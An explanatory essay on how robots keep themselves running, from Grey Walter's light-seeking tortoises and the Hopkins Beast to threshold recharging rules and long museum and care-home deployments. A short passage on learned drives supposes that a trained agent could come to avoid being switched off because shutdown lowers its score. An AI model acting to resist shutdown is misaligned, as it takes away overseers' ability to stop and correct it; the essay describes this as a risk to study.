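# Self-maintenance drives in energy-seeking robots, and what they suggest about learned agents

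## What it means for a machine to maintain itself

Some robot vacuum cleaners drive back to their charging dock when the battery runs low, stay there until they have enough charge, and then resume cleaning where they left off. *Recharge and Resume*, a support page from Roomba maker iRobot, presents this as a routine feature.

Since 1949, engineers have been building robots that find their own power. The early ones were the wheeled "tortoises" of the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter, and recent ones include robots controlled by language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The behaviour has also reached factories. In January, Boston Dynamics (2026), an American robot maker, unveiled a version of its humanoid Atlas that goes to a charging station by itself when its power runs low, swaps its batteries and returns to work. The company says the battery lasts four hours in typical use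 and the swap takes less than three minutes. Engineers designed this behaviour into both the tortoises and Atlas. But a machine that learns by trial and error may come to protect its own operation without being designed to, and much of the interest in these robots comes from that possibility.

A *self-maintenance drive* is any mechanism that makes a machine act to keep itself able to operate, for example by recharging. Psychologists use "drive" for hunger and thirst, but here the word describes only what the mechanism does and implies no feeling. A robot vacuum need not feel anything to return to its dock when its battery is low. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026), a review of machines that monitor their own internal state, uses the same restriction. In the review's terms, a reading that the machine merely records or displays is telemetry, and it becomes part of self-regulation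 only when it changes what the machine does. A low-battery lamp on a cordless drill is therefore not a drive, but a rule that sends a robot to recharge when such a lamp comes on is one.

One can study when a machine goes to recharge, and who can stop it, without settling whether it is autonomous in the way that organisms are. Some researchers would still object to the word "itself". *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) argues that a living thing is autonomous because its own processes keep producing it, and because those processes would run down without the organisation they sustain. A robot with a charger does not produce itself in this way. Engineers built its body and chose its goals, and on this view the goals remain the designer's however lifelike the robot's behaviour. The objection fairly identifies a real difference between a robot and a bacterium.

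### Energy, damage and the off switch

"Self-preservation" covers at least three kinds of behaviour, which writers often fail to distinguish. A machine may seek energy, as the vacuum does. It may avoid damage, for instance by backing away from a staircase or cutting the power to an overheating motor. Or it may resist being switched off, by evading or disabling whatever people use to stop it.

Seeking energy does not entail the other two. A Roomba that returns to its dock to charge also pauses when a person presses its CLEAN button, according to one iRobot manual. To shut the robot down for storage, the owner takes it off the dock and holds a button for ten seconds, according to another. The owner does not have to override the charging behaviour first.

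A movement that looks like damage avoidance may be meant to protect someone else. Atlas pauses when a person walks within a certain distance and waits for them to pass. Because this pause is for the person's safety, it shouldn't be counted as self-maintenance.

### Thermostats, set points and essential variables

A thermostat is about the simplest machine that keeps something steady. *Design for a Brain* (1952), by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, describes one that heats a bath of water with a gas flame. As the water warms, a capsule swells and moves a lever, which closes the gas tap a little and shrinks the flame. When the water cools, the same chain runs the other way. This is *feedback*, because the flame and the temperature affect each other. The *set point* is the level at which the system should hold the regulated quantity, in this case the temperature that the user selects.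 When the user changes the set point, the temperature follows, and Ashby was content to call this goal-seeking. He saw nothing mysterious in it, and remarked that when a pendulum pushed to the right swings back to the left, a medieval scholar would have said that it seeks the centre.

If the lever is connected the wrong way round, though, a warm bath gets more gas and grows warmer, which Ashby called a runaway. He listed six links in the chain and pointed out that the stability belongs to the whole chain, not to any single part. A robot's recharging likewise depends on the battery gauge, the program, the wheels and a dock within reach. If someone pushes the dock behind a sofa, recharging fails even though every part inside the robot is intact.

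Living bodies do many jobs of this kind at once. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word *homeostasis* for them, from Greek roots meaning "similar" and "standing still". He chose "similar" over "same" because conditions inside a healthy body vary within a range (Billman, 2020, *Homeostasis*). *A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) divides a homeostatic mechanism into five parts. A sensor measures the regulated quantity, and something in the system fixes the quantity's normal range, the set point. An error detector compares the measurement with the set point. A controller turns the difference into a command, which effectors such as sweat glands or muscles carry out.

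A low-battery rule has most of these parts in some form, but it works differently from the mechanisms Modell and colleagues describe. Those act continuously, and more strongly as the error grows. The vacuum cleans as usual until its charge falls to a set level, then switches completely to recharging. This is called a *threshold rule*. The vacuum stops charging at a higher level than the one that made it start. Some Roombas keep a map of what they have cleaned, and iRobot has them charge only enough to finish the floor, so the level at which they stop depends on how much floor is left.

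Not every machine with a set point maintains itself. Cruise control, an example that Modell and colleagues use, holds a car at the speed the driver chose, even uphill or into the wind, but does nothing to keep the car from running out of fuel.

Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, trace the thermostat picture to the cyberneticists, the mid-century students of control in animals and machines, and argue that Cannon meant something much broader by homeostasis. Set points can move. A mammal defends a higher body temperature during a fever and a lower one during hibernation. Bodies also act before anything has gone wrong, which the biologist Martin Moore-Ede called predictive homeostasis. A robot that tops up a half-full battery before a long trip is likewise acting before there is an error to correct, so a thermostat is a poor model of it.

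Ashby called the quantities a machine has to keep steady its *essential variables*. A man's systolic blood pressure is one, because he soon dies if it drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one has no further effect. Essential variables are closely tied to survival and to one another, so a large change in any of them sooner or later changes the others. To find them, an experimenter starts animals of one species from many different states and observes which deviations fade and which grow until the animal has become something quite different, such as a dead animal. Survival can then be defined, without referring to minds or wishes, as every essential variable staying within its limits. Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps them there.

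Self-maintenance includes behaviour as well as internal regulation, as blood sugar shows. Its concentration has to stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When it falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline and the liver turns its stores into glucose. The fall also makes the animal hungrier, and it goes to eat. Ashby treated the glandular response and the eating as the same kind of process. He placed a thirsty fish, which only has to swallow, at one end of a continuous series, and a thirsty antelope, which must search, travel and find a way down to the river, at the other. A robot vacuum that crosses a room to reach its dock belongs at the antelope's end.

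A robot's essential variables include battery charge and motor temperature. Scratches on its casing, like an animal's hair, don't matter to its survival. According to Di Paolo's (2006) lecture slides on Ashby's ideas, an organism outside its limits risks disintegration and death. A robot with a flat battery stops, but anyone with a charger can usually restart it, though a robot that loses power in flight may be damaged in the crash. Survival for a robot therefore means staying able to operate, and losing that ability is usually reversible.

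### Built-in and instrumental drives

The vacuum's return to its dock is a *built-in drive*, because a designer wrote it directly into the program as a rule. Designers can also build in a drive as a circuit, as a constraint that the controller must not violate, or as a reward for keeping the battery charged.

An *instrumental drive*, by contrast, arises because it serves another goal. Suppose a robot vacuum has no charging rule, and its program changes by trial and error, scoring a point for every square metre it cleans. If the working day lasts longer than one battery charge, versions of the program that visit the dock will clean more floor than versions that let the battery run out. After enough trials, the robot may well visit the dock regularly, even though nobody programmed it to and the score doesn't include battery level. Some theorists argue that almost any goal similarly favours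 staying in operation, because a machine that has stopped running can't pursue it.

The vacuum that learned to recharge and the one with a built-in charging rule look alike until the task changes. If the working day is cut to ten minutes, the learned program gains nothing by charging, so the habit can fade with further training, while the built-in rule still triggers at the same battery level. The instrumental drive can also extend to avoiding the off button, because if the score counts only clean floor, being switched off lowers it just as a flat battery does. Whether a learner ever acts on that incentive depends on what it can sense and do, and on whether anyone switched it off during training.

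Di Paolo and Iizuka describe a graded version of the same contrast. A designer can program a robot to go to a green light when its battery is low, select for robots that keep their batteries charged while they explore, or, more loosely, select for robots that explore indefinitely. The first two methods build the drive in. Under the third, any charging that appears is instrumental, because only exploring counts toward the score. Specifying less leaves more room for surprises, including a robot that draws on an energy source nobody intended.

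### How people make a controller

A robot's *controller* is the circuit or program that turns sensor readings into movement. Where a drive comes from depends a good deal on how people made the controller.

An engineer can design a controller by hand, deciding in advance what the robot does for each sensor reading. The vacuum's charging rule was designed this way, and anyone with access to the program can find the lines that send the robot back to its charger.

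*Artificial evolution* starts with a population of random controllers, tests each one and scores it with a *fitness function*. The computer copies the high scorers with small random changes, discards the rest and repeats this over many generations. The process does not always produce the behavior researchers want. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe an experiment by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey in which a robot had to learn whether a light was near a hidden goal or far from it. When the score counted only goals found, evolution produced a fixed habit, such as always moving left, which succeeded half the time. Learning evolved only after the researchers gave extra points, in the early generations, for approaching the light. Similarly, a habit like recharging does not evolve merely because it would help the robot.

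*Reinforcement learning* trains a controller by reward. The learner, called an *agent*, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make actions that lead to a higher total more likely. Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones, by a fixed factor per time step (*discounting*), and the agent's *horizon* is how far ahead consequences still count. An agent with a horizon of a few minutes gains little from a battery that will last until evening. A designer can build in a self-maintenance drive by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the battery strays from its proper range, as Candia-Rivera proposes.

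A *language model* is a large neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Developers usually train it further on human ratings or other rewards. To steer a robot, the model receives a description of the situation, including the battery level, and produces an instruction that other software carries out. The training text describes many people and fictional machines trying to stay alive. A model may reproduce some of this behavior even though no designer built it in and it never earned the model a higher score. The labels "built-in" and "instrumental" fit such behavior badly.

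Real robots mix these methods. *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that walking in humanoids now comes largely from learning in simulation, while a vision-language-action model, a relative of the language model, turns camera images and spoken instructions into arm and hand movements. Engineers can add a hand-written battery rule on top of both.

### Four questions to ask of any drive

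What does the machine sense? What starts the behaviour, and what ends it? What does the behaviour outrank? And who can overrule it?

The vacuum senses its battery charge and returns to its dock when the charge is low. It stays there until it has enough charge to resume cleaning or until a maximum charging time runs out. Charging typically takes from 85 minutes to four hours, depending on the model. Charging takes priority over cleaning, but anyone who can reach the buttons can override the robot. Atlas seems to work in much the same way, except perhaps in how far people can override it. Operators can steer it with a headset or a tablet and assign it work through fleet software, but it is unclear from Boston Dynamics' announcement whether their commands interrupt a robot that is on its way to change its batteries.

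How well a machine maintains itself is separate from how well it obeys, as Ashby's later book *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) helps to show. Ashby drew a regulator with two inputs. One carries disturbances, which the regulator works to cancel, and the other carries orders from whoever sets the target. A perfect regulator gives that person complete control, because it reaches any target they choose despite the disturbances. A machine can therefore guard its battery very well and still be fully obedient. Problems arise when a human intervention arrives through the disturbance input. If someone stands between a robot and its dock, a good regulator steers the robot around them as it would around a chair. A stop button works because the designer gave it a separate input.

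## Grey Walter's tortoises: hunger from a fading battery

W. Grey Walter built the first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949, according to the University of the West of England's *The Grey Walter Online Archive*. Walter directed physiology at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, where he studied the electrical rhythms of the brain, and the tortoises were a home project. He and Vivian, his wife and longtime colleague, made them from war-surplus parts and gears from old clocks and gas meters. Each was a three-wheeled vehicle under a loose shell. Walter wanted Elsie, the second of the pair, to return to a lighted hutch and recharge when its battery ran down.

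Walter built the tortoises to test his suspicion that the richness of the connections between brain cells mattered more than their number. A model with as many parts as the human brain, which he put at ten billion cells, would have been far too large and needed far too much power, but a very small machine could test the idea. By his count, even two elements, A and B, allow seven arrangements: neither is active, A is active alone, B is active alone, both are active independently, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other. Two artificial nerve cells might therefore be enough for a fair range of behaviour.

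Walter published little about how the tortoises worked, and the published circuit is hard to follow. The computer scientist Owen Holland searched the institute's archive and, in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), published the first complete version of the operating notes that Walter wrote around 1960. With these notes and a circuit diagram from the same archive, a reader can follow a signal from the photocell to the wheels. The diagram is of six later tortoises that Walter's technician, Bunny Warren, built in 1951, but UWE describes Elmer and Elsie's circuit as only slightly different and working the same way.

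### From the photocell to the wheels

An upright spindle carries a photocell at the top and the front wheel at the bottom. One motor drives the wheel forward. Another turns the whole spindle, always in the same direction, so the tortoise steers and scans the room with one movement. A shroud blocks light from every side except the front, so the photocell responds only to light from the direction the wheel points.

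The photocell feeds the first of two valves, the vacuum tubes used as amplifiers before transistors, and the first valve feeds the second. Each valve also controls a relay, a switch worked by an electromagnet. When enough current flows through the valve, its relay turns on and sends battery power to the driving motor. When the current drops, the relay turns off and sends the power to the steering motor. Relay 2 connects directly to the battery, while relay 1 gets its power through the headlamp and a resistor and can deliver only about half as much.

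Walter's notes describe four patterns of behaviour, with a letter for each. They follow from the positions of the two relays.

| Pattern | Trigger | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving motor | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: exploring | Darkness | On | Off | Half speed | Full speed |
| P: approaching a light | Moderate light | On | On | Full speed | Stopped |
| N: veering from a light | Bright light | Off | On | Full speed | Half speed |
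| O: butting past an obstacle | Pressed or tilted shell | Alternating | Alternating, opposite to relay 1 | Half and full speed by turns | Full and half speed by turns |

In the dark, the first valve passes its full current and holds relay 1 on, while the second passes too little to turn on relay 2. The tortoise creeps forward with its front wheel constantly turning, and traces a looping path like that of a point on a rolling wheel.

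A moderate light reduces the current in the first valve slightly. The change is too small to release relay 1, but the second valve amplifies it enough to turn on relay 2. The steering stops and the tortoise speeds forward. Its front wheel has usually stopped at a slight angle, so the tortoise drifts off the beam. Relay 2 then turns off, and the spindle makes nearly a whole turn before the photocell picks up the light again. Each run starts from a better heading than the one before, so the tortoise reaches the lamp in a series of clumsy corrections.

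Close to a bright lamp, the light is strong enough to release relay 1 without the second stage of amplification. The steering motor restarts at half speed while the driving motor stays at full speed, and the tortoise curves away. Walter described this as a search for the best level of light rather than the most light, and counted it as negative feedback, the principle of the thermostat. The circuit regulated the amount of light on the photocell in this way.

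The shell hangs on a rubber mount, and a knock or a steep slope pushes it against a switch. The switch connects the output of the second valve to the input of the first, which turns the amplifier into an oscillator. The relays then flip about once a second between the positions for darkness and those for bright light. According to *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, an appendix to Walter's book *The Living Brain* (1953), the tortoise spends about a third of this time steering hard while pushing gently, and the rest pushing hard while steering gently. "M. speculatrix" is short for *Machina speculatrix*, the mock-Latin species name Walter gave the tortoises because they explored.

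While the shell presses on the switch, the circuit oscillates and can't amplify, so the tortoise doesn't respond to light, however bright. Avoiding obstacles thus takes priority over seeking light, although no part of the circuit compares or ranks the two.

### The recharging scheme

Boden explains in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* that Elsie's name came from "Electro-mechanical robot, Light-Sensitive with Internal and External stability". The "internal stability" was the tortoise's supposed ability to maintain its own energy supply, roughly as homeostasis does for a body. This ability depended on a quirk of the amplifier, whose gain (the factor by which it magnifies a signal) fell as the batteries ran down.

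Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a battery charger in the hutch, and connected the charger's terminals to contacts on the floor. In Holland's account of the intended behavior, a tortoise with a fresh battery approaches the lamp, gets too much light, and veers away before it enters the hutch. As the battery runs down and the gain falls, the same lamp no longer produces a strong enough signal to release relay 1. The steering motor stays off, so the tortoise carries on through the door and onto the contacts. The charging system stops it from moving until the battery is full. By then the gain is back to normal, so the lamp repels the tortoise again and it leaves.

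This "hunger" would grow gradually rather than start at a particular moment. Walter points out in his notes that the brightness of a lamp falls with the square of the distance. Suppose that a tortoise with a fresh battery turns away two feet from the lamp, and that with a weaker battery it takes four times as much light to release relay 1. The tortoise will then get within one foot of the lamp before it turns away. This distance keeps shrinking as the battery fades, until the tortoise can reach the charging contacts before it turns.

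Relay 2, which stops the scanning when the photocell picks up a light, depends on the same amplifier, so a loss of gain should also make a distant lamp harder to detect. The tortoise would therefore have the most trouble finding its hutch from across a room when it most needed to recharge.

The circuit had no battery gauge, no set point for charge and nothing to compare the two. It also couldn't tell the hutch's lamp from any other. Following light led a tortoise to electricity only because Walter had put the lamp and the charger in the same box. If he had moved the charger across the room, a tortoise with a failing battery would still have driven up to the lamp. *Accomplishments of an Artefact*, a typescript from 1953 or later that Holland thinks is probably Walter's, describes a tortoise going back and forth between two candles until something else attracts it or it "perishes for want of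 nourishment".

If the arrangement worked, it was still a built-in self-maintenance drive, though an odd one, because nobody designed the amplifier to weaken. Walter noticed that it did and set up the hutch to exploit this.

Obstacle avoidance took priority over recharging, as it did over any approach to light, so a tortoise with an almost flat battery would keep butting at a chair leg with the hutch in full view. A person could easily override this behavior with a lever at the back that switched the tortoise on and off. The circuit did not respond to a hand reaching for the lever, though a push on the shell would set off the usual butting and turning.

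### The evidence that it worked

Holland considers the scheme sound in principle, but found no record of a tortoise completing the cycle with full success. Walter acknowledged in *The Living Brain* that the arrangement was far from perfect. He wrote that "if left to themselves, a majority of the creatures would perish by the wayside", having spent their energy looking for light or struggling with obstacles and each other.

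The tortoises had little time in which they could have succeeded at recharging themselves. According to *M. speculatrix*, an online history of the machine, only Elsie could recharge automatically, and only for a short period, while Elmer had plugs at the back for charging by hand. Both tortoises were unreliable and needed frequent attention. Then the lamp set the hutch on fire. Walter's replacement hutch had a lamp, but nobody ever fitted a new charger, so a tortoise that returned to it could not have recharged.

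A BBC newsreel from about 1950 shows Elsie making straight for its hutch, while the commentator says that it automatically runs home to be charged when its batteries begin to fail. Holland thinks that somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering for this shot, because a working tortoise reaches a light by repeatedly losing it and finding it again, and would not normally travel in a straight line. The shot is no use as evidence of hunger, because a tortoise that can't steer won't turn away from a lamp whatever the state of its battery. Holland also noticed that one of the two tortoises failed to respond to obstacles, and that part of the film runs at double speed.

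The photographs are better evidence. In late 1949 or 1950, someone fixed candles to the tortoises' shells and took long exposures in Walter's house, so each path appears as a streak of light. Several show Elsie entering the hutch, and Holland accepts that the lamp guided it there, but the photographs don't show how much charge the battery had. The typescript presents two of these runs as "simple goal-seeking" and mentions the "feeding hutch" but not a low battery. Holland remarks that by then the idea of internal stability seemed "to have melted away".

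Hunger was supposed to work by suppressing pattern N, the turn away from bright light, but the photographs also leave doubt about whether pattern N worked reliably. One shows Elsie approaching a lamp and then circling it at a distance. According to the typescript, the lamp's brilliance repelled it. Holland points out that patterns P and E alone could have produced the same trace. The tortoise would run towards the lamp, drift off the beam and start scanning again, so it would fail to reach the light and seem to be avoiding it. If pattern N was unreliable, Elsie could have driven into the hutch with a full battery.

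Later machines haven't shown the effect either. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a technical history, reports that nobody observed it in a restored tortoise from the 1951 batch, and that replicas of that batch haven't shown it. It suggests that the effect may only need finely adjusted relay contacts and the right amount of background light. These failures count against the scheme, but they don't settle what Elsie did in 1949, because the later machines were built differently. Elsie had a different type of first valve from the 1951 machines, and the two replicas that UWE helped to build in 1995 have modern motors.

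It isn't certain that the amplifier was responsible. In a 1951 article, reprinted in part in *Grey Walter's Tortoises*, K. H. Fletcher instead attributed the "hungry" tortoise's behaviour to a battery too weak to turn the steering motor. In bright light, relay 1 releases as usual and sends power to the motor, but the motor doesn't move, so the tortoise carries on towards the lamp. Checking the headlamp could in principle have distinguished the two explanations. It goes out when both relays are on, as they would be if the amplifier had weakened, but it should glow, perhaps faintly, if relay 1 is sending current to a stalled motor. There is no sign that anyone checked. Fletcher may have seen a tortoise run into the hutch and guessed at the reason, a possibility raised in *Grey Walter's Tortoises*, or he may only have been repeating what he had heard.

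### How the story outgrew the machine

In February 1948, before Walter had built any tortoises, the *Daily Express* reported that he had made one that liked women, disliked men and sulked for days if teased. Walter replied that such a machine should be possible in theory, and that he planned to make one if he had time. After he had built Elmer and Elsie, TIME's *Science* pages called them "happy beasties" and said that bright light led the tortoises to their food.

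Accounts of the tortoises still repeat the recharging story, although the charger itself did not last. In a caption on Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*, the tortoises dance near the hutch until their batteries run low, then go in. Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* (2026) also describes them visiting a hutch to recharge. Even Rettschlag's *Maschinenverhalten* (2025), a German study of how Walter and the media staged the tortoises for the public, describes them returning to their charging stations after a while to "rest".

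Walter encouraged such readings. A notice above the hutch asked visitors not to feed the machines, and his list of the qualities a model animal should have included curiosity, self-regulation and free will. Scientific American mentioned free will in its summary of his 1950 article, *An Imitation of Life*. The typescript describes Elmer and Elsie circling each other in the dark until someone turns on the hutch light, when they break off into "ruthless competition" for the source of nourishment. Two light-seeking vehicles with full batteries would converge on a lamp in the same way. Holland adds that the candles on the tortoises' backs were bright enough to attract a tortoise, so these candles, which were there for the photographs, may partly explain the courtship beforehand as well.

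The typescript's claim of self-recognition has a similar problem. Elsie's headlamp went out when the photocell picked up a light, so in front of a mirror the lamp was supposed to flicker and make the tortoise jig about in a way it did nowhere else. In the surviving photograph, though, Elsie alternates regularly between approaching the mirror and backing off. Holland thinks it was probably driving towards the reflection of its own candle and bumping into the glass.

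But Walter could be cautious about interpreting the tortoises' behavior. In his notes, he explains that a tortoise on its way to a lamp will sometimes push lightweight obstacles aside until they seem neatly arranged along the wall. He warns that this tidiness "looks very sensible" but comes from simple reflexes acting on one another.

For nearly thirty years most scientists dismissed the tortoises as toys, and Boden thinks the publicity was partly to blame. Holland's reassessment restores much of their reputation. He regards them as the first robots in which complex behaviour came from a few simple reflexes interacting with the surroundings, an approach that robotics took up again in the 1980s. He also finds that much of the surviving record agrees with Walter's descriptions, though the recharging cycle is among the exceptions.

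Elsie's hunger, if it ever occurred, was a side effect of cheap electronics, and nobody could have discovered this by watching her. Walter had recognised the general problem when he counted the seven arrangements of two elements. He argued that an observer could identify four of them from behaviour alone, but would have to interfere with the system to find out which element was driving the other. A simple experiment would have been to turn down the amplifier in a tortoise with a full battery. If Walter's explanation was right, the tortoise would have driven into the hutch as though its battery were low, whereas a robot that checks its battery would have gone on exploring.

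## Recharging at a set battery level: the Hopkins Beast and its successors

In the early 1960s, engineers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Maryland built two robots that did check their batteries. The press called the second one the Beast. Both travelled the laboratory's corridors and recharged from ordinary wall sockets, so they needed no hutch like Elsie's. APL paid for the work with its own money, aiming to build machines for the Moon, Mars and the sea floor, where a radio command may arrive too late to save a robot, or not at all.

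### Finding a socket by touch

The earlier robot, Mod I, rolled along with a retractable arm against the wall. Two microswitches at the end of the arm kept contact with the wall, and two more detected the outline of a socket's cover plate. Johns Hopkins APL's *The Mobile Automaton* (1962) describes the recharging procedure. When its battery charge fell to a set level, Mod I stopped at the next cover plate it met and pushed two prongs into the socket. If current flowed, it stayed until an ammeter showed enough charge. If the socket was dead, it pulled the prongs out at once and moved on. The controller was a network of logic gates with 17 on-off inputs, mostly from microswitches, and six on-off outputs that controlled all the robot's actions.

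Mod I hardly searched for power. It followed the wall whatever its battery level, and a low charge only changed what it did at the next socket. It could use sockets at only one height.

The Beast, or Mod II, could handle more kinds of socket. Ron McConnell, who worked on it as a student engineer, described the method in letters published on the cyberneticzoo web page *1962-5*. The Beast felt for something as wide as a cover plate, then moved its head up and down to find the top and bottom. Some sockets were upside down, so if the prongs didn't go in, it tried again with them the other way up. If they went in but no current flowed, a function called THWIT, for "The Hell With It", unplugged the robot and made it move on.

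The engineers later added sonar, made from the ultrasonic parts of television remote controls, so the Beast could travel down the middle of a corridor. They also added a sensor to spot cover plates from across the hall. Moravec (1998), in *Hopkins Beast*, describes this sensor as a photocell circuit, but McConnell remembered a video tube, and the Computer History Museum's *The Beast at Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab* also lists video imaging.

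The corridors were more dangerous than the team had expected, with stairwells, hanging cables and open doors into cluttered offices. Switches under the robot detected the edge of a stair. The engineers also wired in routines for escaping other traps, including one that shook the robot loose and another that spun it round. A timer ended any behaviour that went on too long.

People could trigger the recharging behaviour by radio, even when the battery was full, with a command that amounted to "You are hungry". Unlike Elsie's supposed hunger, the trigger was a separate signal that an engineer could switch on and watch.

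### How long the robots ran

Mod I's longest run on its own was 21 hours, according to APL's 1962 article. It went round a loop of two halls and two connecting corridors and plugged in about 25 times at four sockets, or roughly once every 50 minutes.

The Beast's record is less certain. The website *1962-5* is the only source for the figure of 40.6 hours for its longest run, which ended in a simple mechanical failure. McConnell, a member of the team, wrote in letters that the run lasted "over 40 hours" and gave the same cause. Watson and Scheidt (2005), in *Autonomous Systems*, a survey from APL, confirm that the laboratory demonstrated the robot in 1964, but their account of the demonstration includes no running time.

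The 40 hours may not have been consecutive. A reporter from *Mechanix Illustrated* visited in 1964 (cyberneticzoo reprints the article in *1962-3*). On the Friday before the visit, the Beast had plugged itself in during a survival test. The engineers wheeled it to their workshop to finish charging, left it off over the weekend, and on Monday returned it to the same socket to continue the test. If they ran the record attempt the same way, it could have included breaks.

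The Beast seems to have spent most of its time charging. The website's totals are 1,669 hours of charging out of 1,929 hours of running, or 87 per cent, and a *Science News Letter* report from March 1964 gives more than three-quarters. But McConnell put the battery life at about three hours, and the reporter's hosts expected a charge to take about 40 minutes, which would keep the robot at the socket for less than a fifth of the time. Either most charges took much longer, or the totals include hours on a charger in the workshop.

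Charging also heated the circuits, which worked abnormally until they cooled. While the reporter was at lunch, the Beast left its socket early and began to stop, start and change behaviour erratically.

### The threshold rule, step by step

Leaving aside the details of prongs and cover plates, the Beast followed a procedure that robots still use:

1. Monitor the battery charge during the task.
2. When the charge falls to a lower level, suspend the task.
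3. Travel to a charger, or search for one.
4. Dock, by lining up the contacts and connecting them.
5. Check that current is flowing. If it isn't, try again or go to another charger.
6. Charge until the battery reaches an upper level.
7. Disconnect and resume the task.

The same rule, with a landing place instead of a socket, sends many drones home when their batteries run low.

The two levels matter because a robot with only one can get stuck between its dock and its work. Suppose a robot works four minutes' drive from its dock, uses half a percentage point of charge per minute of driving and gains one point per minute of charging. If its only level is 20 per cent, it turns back at 20, arrives with 18 and charges for two minutes. It then leaves with 20 per cent, drops below the level almost immediately and turns round, so it never gets back to work.

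With an upper level of 25 per cent, the same robot charges for seven minutes, drives for four, works for six and drives back for four, so it works 29 per cent of the time. With an upper level of 90 per cent, it charges for 72 minutes and works for 136, or 63 per cent of the time. Engineers call the gap between a switch-on level and a switch-off level *hysteresis*. The gap also protects against noisy readings, since a battery's voltage sags when the motors draw a lot of current and recovers when they stop.

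A hobbyist's log in *Keeping Your Robot Awake 24/7 Is Challenging* shows the gap in practice. A small home robot called Carl left its dock at 11.2 volts after three and a half hours of charging, and returned at 8.1 volts after 7.7 hours away. That was its 500th docking. (A battery reads higher while it is charging, so the two voltages aren't directly comparable.)

The lower level has to leave enough charge for the journey to the dock, including any detours. A fixed level doesn't account for distance, so 20 per cent may be far too cautious beside the dock and too little at the other end of the building. It also doesn't account for how urgent the work is.

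### How recharging takes over from the task

Step 2 requires a way for recharging to interrupt whatever else the robot is doing. On the Beast, engineers did this largely by connecting logic circuits with patch cables. In 1986, MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced a more general scheme, the *subsumption architecture*, for mobile robots that would run for long periods without help.

A subsumption controller consists of many behaviours, each connecting some of the sensors to the motors. Brooks explains in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* that all of them are active all the time, and that an almost fixed order of priority settles conflicts between them. When two behaviours send commands to the same wheels, the one with higher priority suppresses the other's commands. The suppressed behaviour keeps running but has no effect until the first one stops sending.

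A robot vacuum could work this way with three behaviours: avoiding obstacles, returning to the dock and cleaning, in that order of priority. While the battery is full, the docking behaviour sends no commands and the cleaning commands reach the wheels. When the charge is low, docking commands replace them. If a chair is in the way, obstacle avoidance briefly controls the wheels. The program never compares the value of a clean floor with the value of a full battery, because the designer already ranked docking above cleaning.

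Priority alone doesn't solve the switching problem. If the docking behaviour is active only below 20 per cent, it stops at 20 per cent and the robot drives off, as in the example with one level. The behaviour needs at least one bit of memory, which it sets when the battery falls to the lower level and clears when the battery reaches the upper one. Brooks required any such robot to behave steadily. It should recharge when its batteries are low and not when they are full, avoid flipping rapidly between conflicting behaviours, and, if its job is to clean floors, get them clean. He conceded that designers had no analytic tools for predicting what conflicts would arise when they combined behaviours. He also reported a major criticism of the original scheme, that the priorities were not explicit in its programming language. It may therefore be hard to tell from a robot's program what recharging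 outranks.

Brooks also suggested that a docking robot could approach a socket without a map or a measured position, as long as the socket appears in every camera frame and its image never shrinks from one frame to the next.

### Sockets and docks

Hardly any robots since the Beast have relied on ordinary sockets. One exception was the PR2, a two-armed robot from the Californian company Willow Garage. The robotics site Hizook reported that it plugged itself into nine different office outlets in June 2009. The conference paper *Autonomous Door Opening and Plugging In with a Personal Robot* (Meeussen, Wise and colleagues, 2010) describes the system. The PR2 located the outlets by camera, and early versions needed a chequerboard pattern on the plug and worked only with orange outlets.

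Marvin, a robot from Intel's research laboratory, had antennas in its plug that picked up the electric field around the live wiring it was looking for, so it could line up the plug without a camera. Hizook preferred plugging into existing outlets to using docking stations, which it called a quick fix. But a dock can have large contacts, a shape that guides the robot in and a known place on the map, and the robots with long service records mostly used docks.

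*Staying Alive* (2002), a conference paper on one such dock, explains why self-charging is useful. Batteries may last only a few hours in heavy use, and recharging by hand takes the robot out of service until a person connects it.

### Weeks and months in service

Museums were among the first places to keep robots running for years. *The Mobot Museum Robot Installations* (Nourbakhsh, Kunz and Willeke, 2003) reports that four robots ran for a combined total of more than seven years during a five-year project. People maintained the robots, so this combined figure is weak evidence of how long one robot could keep itself going.

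In *The STRANDS Project*, Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016) measured individual runs. They put wheeled robots in a security company's offices in England and a large care home in Vienna, where the robots checked fire doors, guided visitors and displayed the daily menu. Each could run for 12 hours on one charge and recharge by itself. The software put charging on the same timetable as the other tasks, instead of letting one behaviour suppress another.

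Over four deployments in 2014 and 2015, the robots operated for 104 days and covered 116 kilometres. The longest run lasted 28 days, just short of the 30-day target, and the average was about 58 hours. Hawes and colleagues compare this with the CoBots, four office robots that covered 1,006 kilometres but could not charge themselves. The CoBots' runs averaged 23 minutes. A robot must be able to charge itself to run for 28 days, but the two projects also had different aims, so charging doesn't explain the whole difference.

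The STRANDS clock measured how long a robot ran without expert help, more than how long it ran without any human help. It reset after an unrecoverable failure or when an expert had to step in without being asked, but not when a robot asked a passer-by for a push. Robots also did not work constantly during long runs. In the 28-day deployment, the robot was busy with tasks for 51 per cent of the time it was allowed to operate.

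Two other projects counted dockings. *Sobi* (2021) describes a service robot that patrolled one floor during office hours for 16 days and covered 66.6 kilometres. In *Learning to Navigate from Scratch using World Models and Curiosity* (2023), a robot learning to navigate returned to its dock when it finished exploring or its battery ran down.

| Record | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
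| *Sobi* | 28 docking attempts | 27 succeeded (96%) |
| *Learning to Navigate*, small space | 596 docking requests | 572 succeeded (96%) |
| *Learning to Navigate*, large space | 1,023 docking requests | 758 succeeded (74%) |
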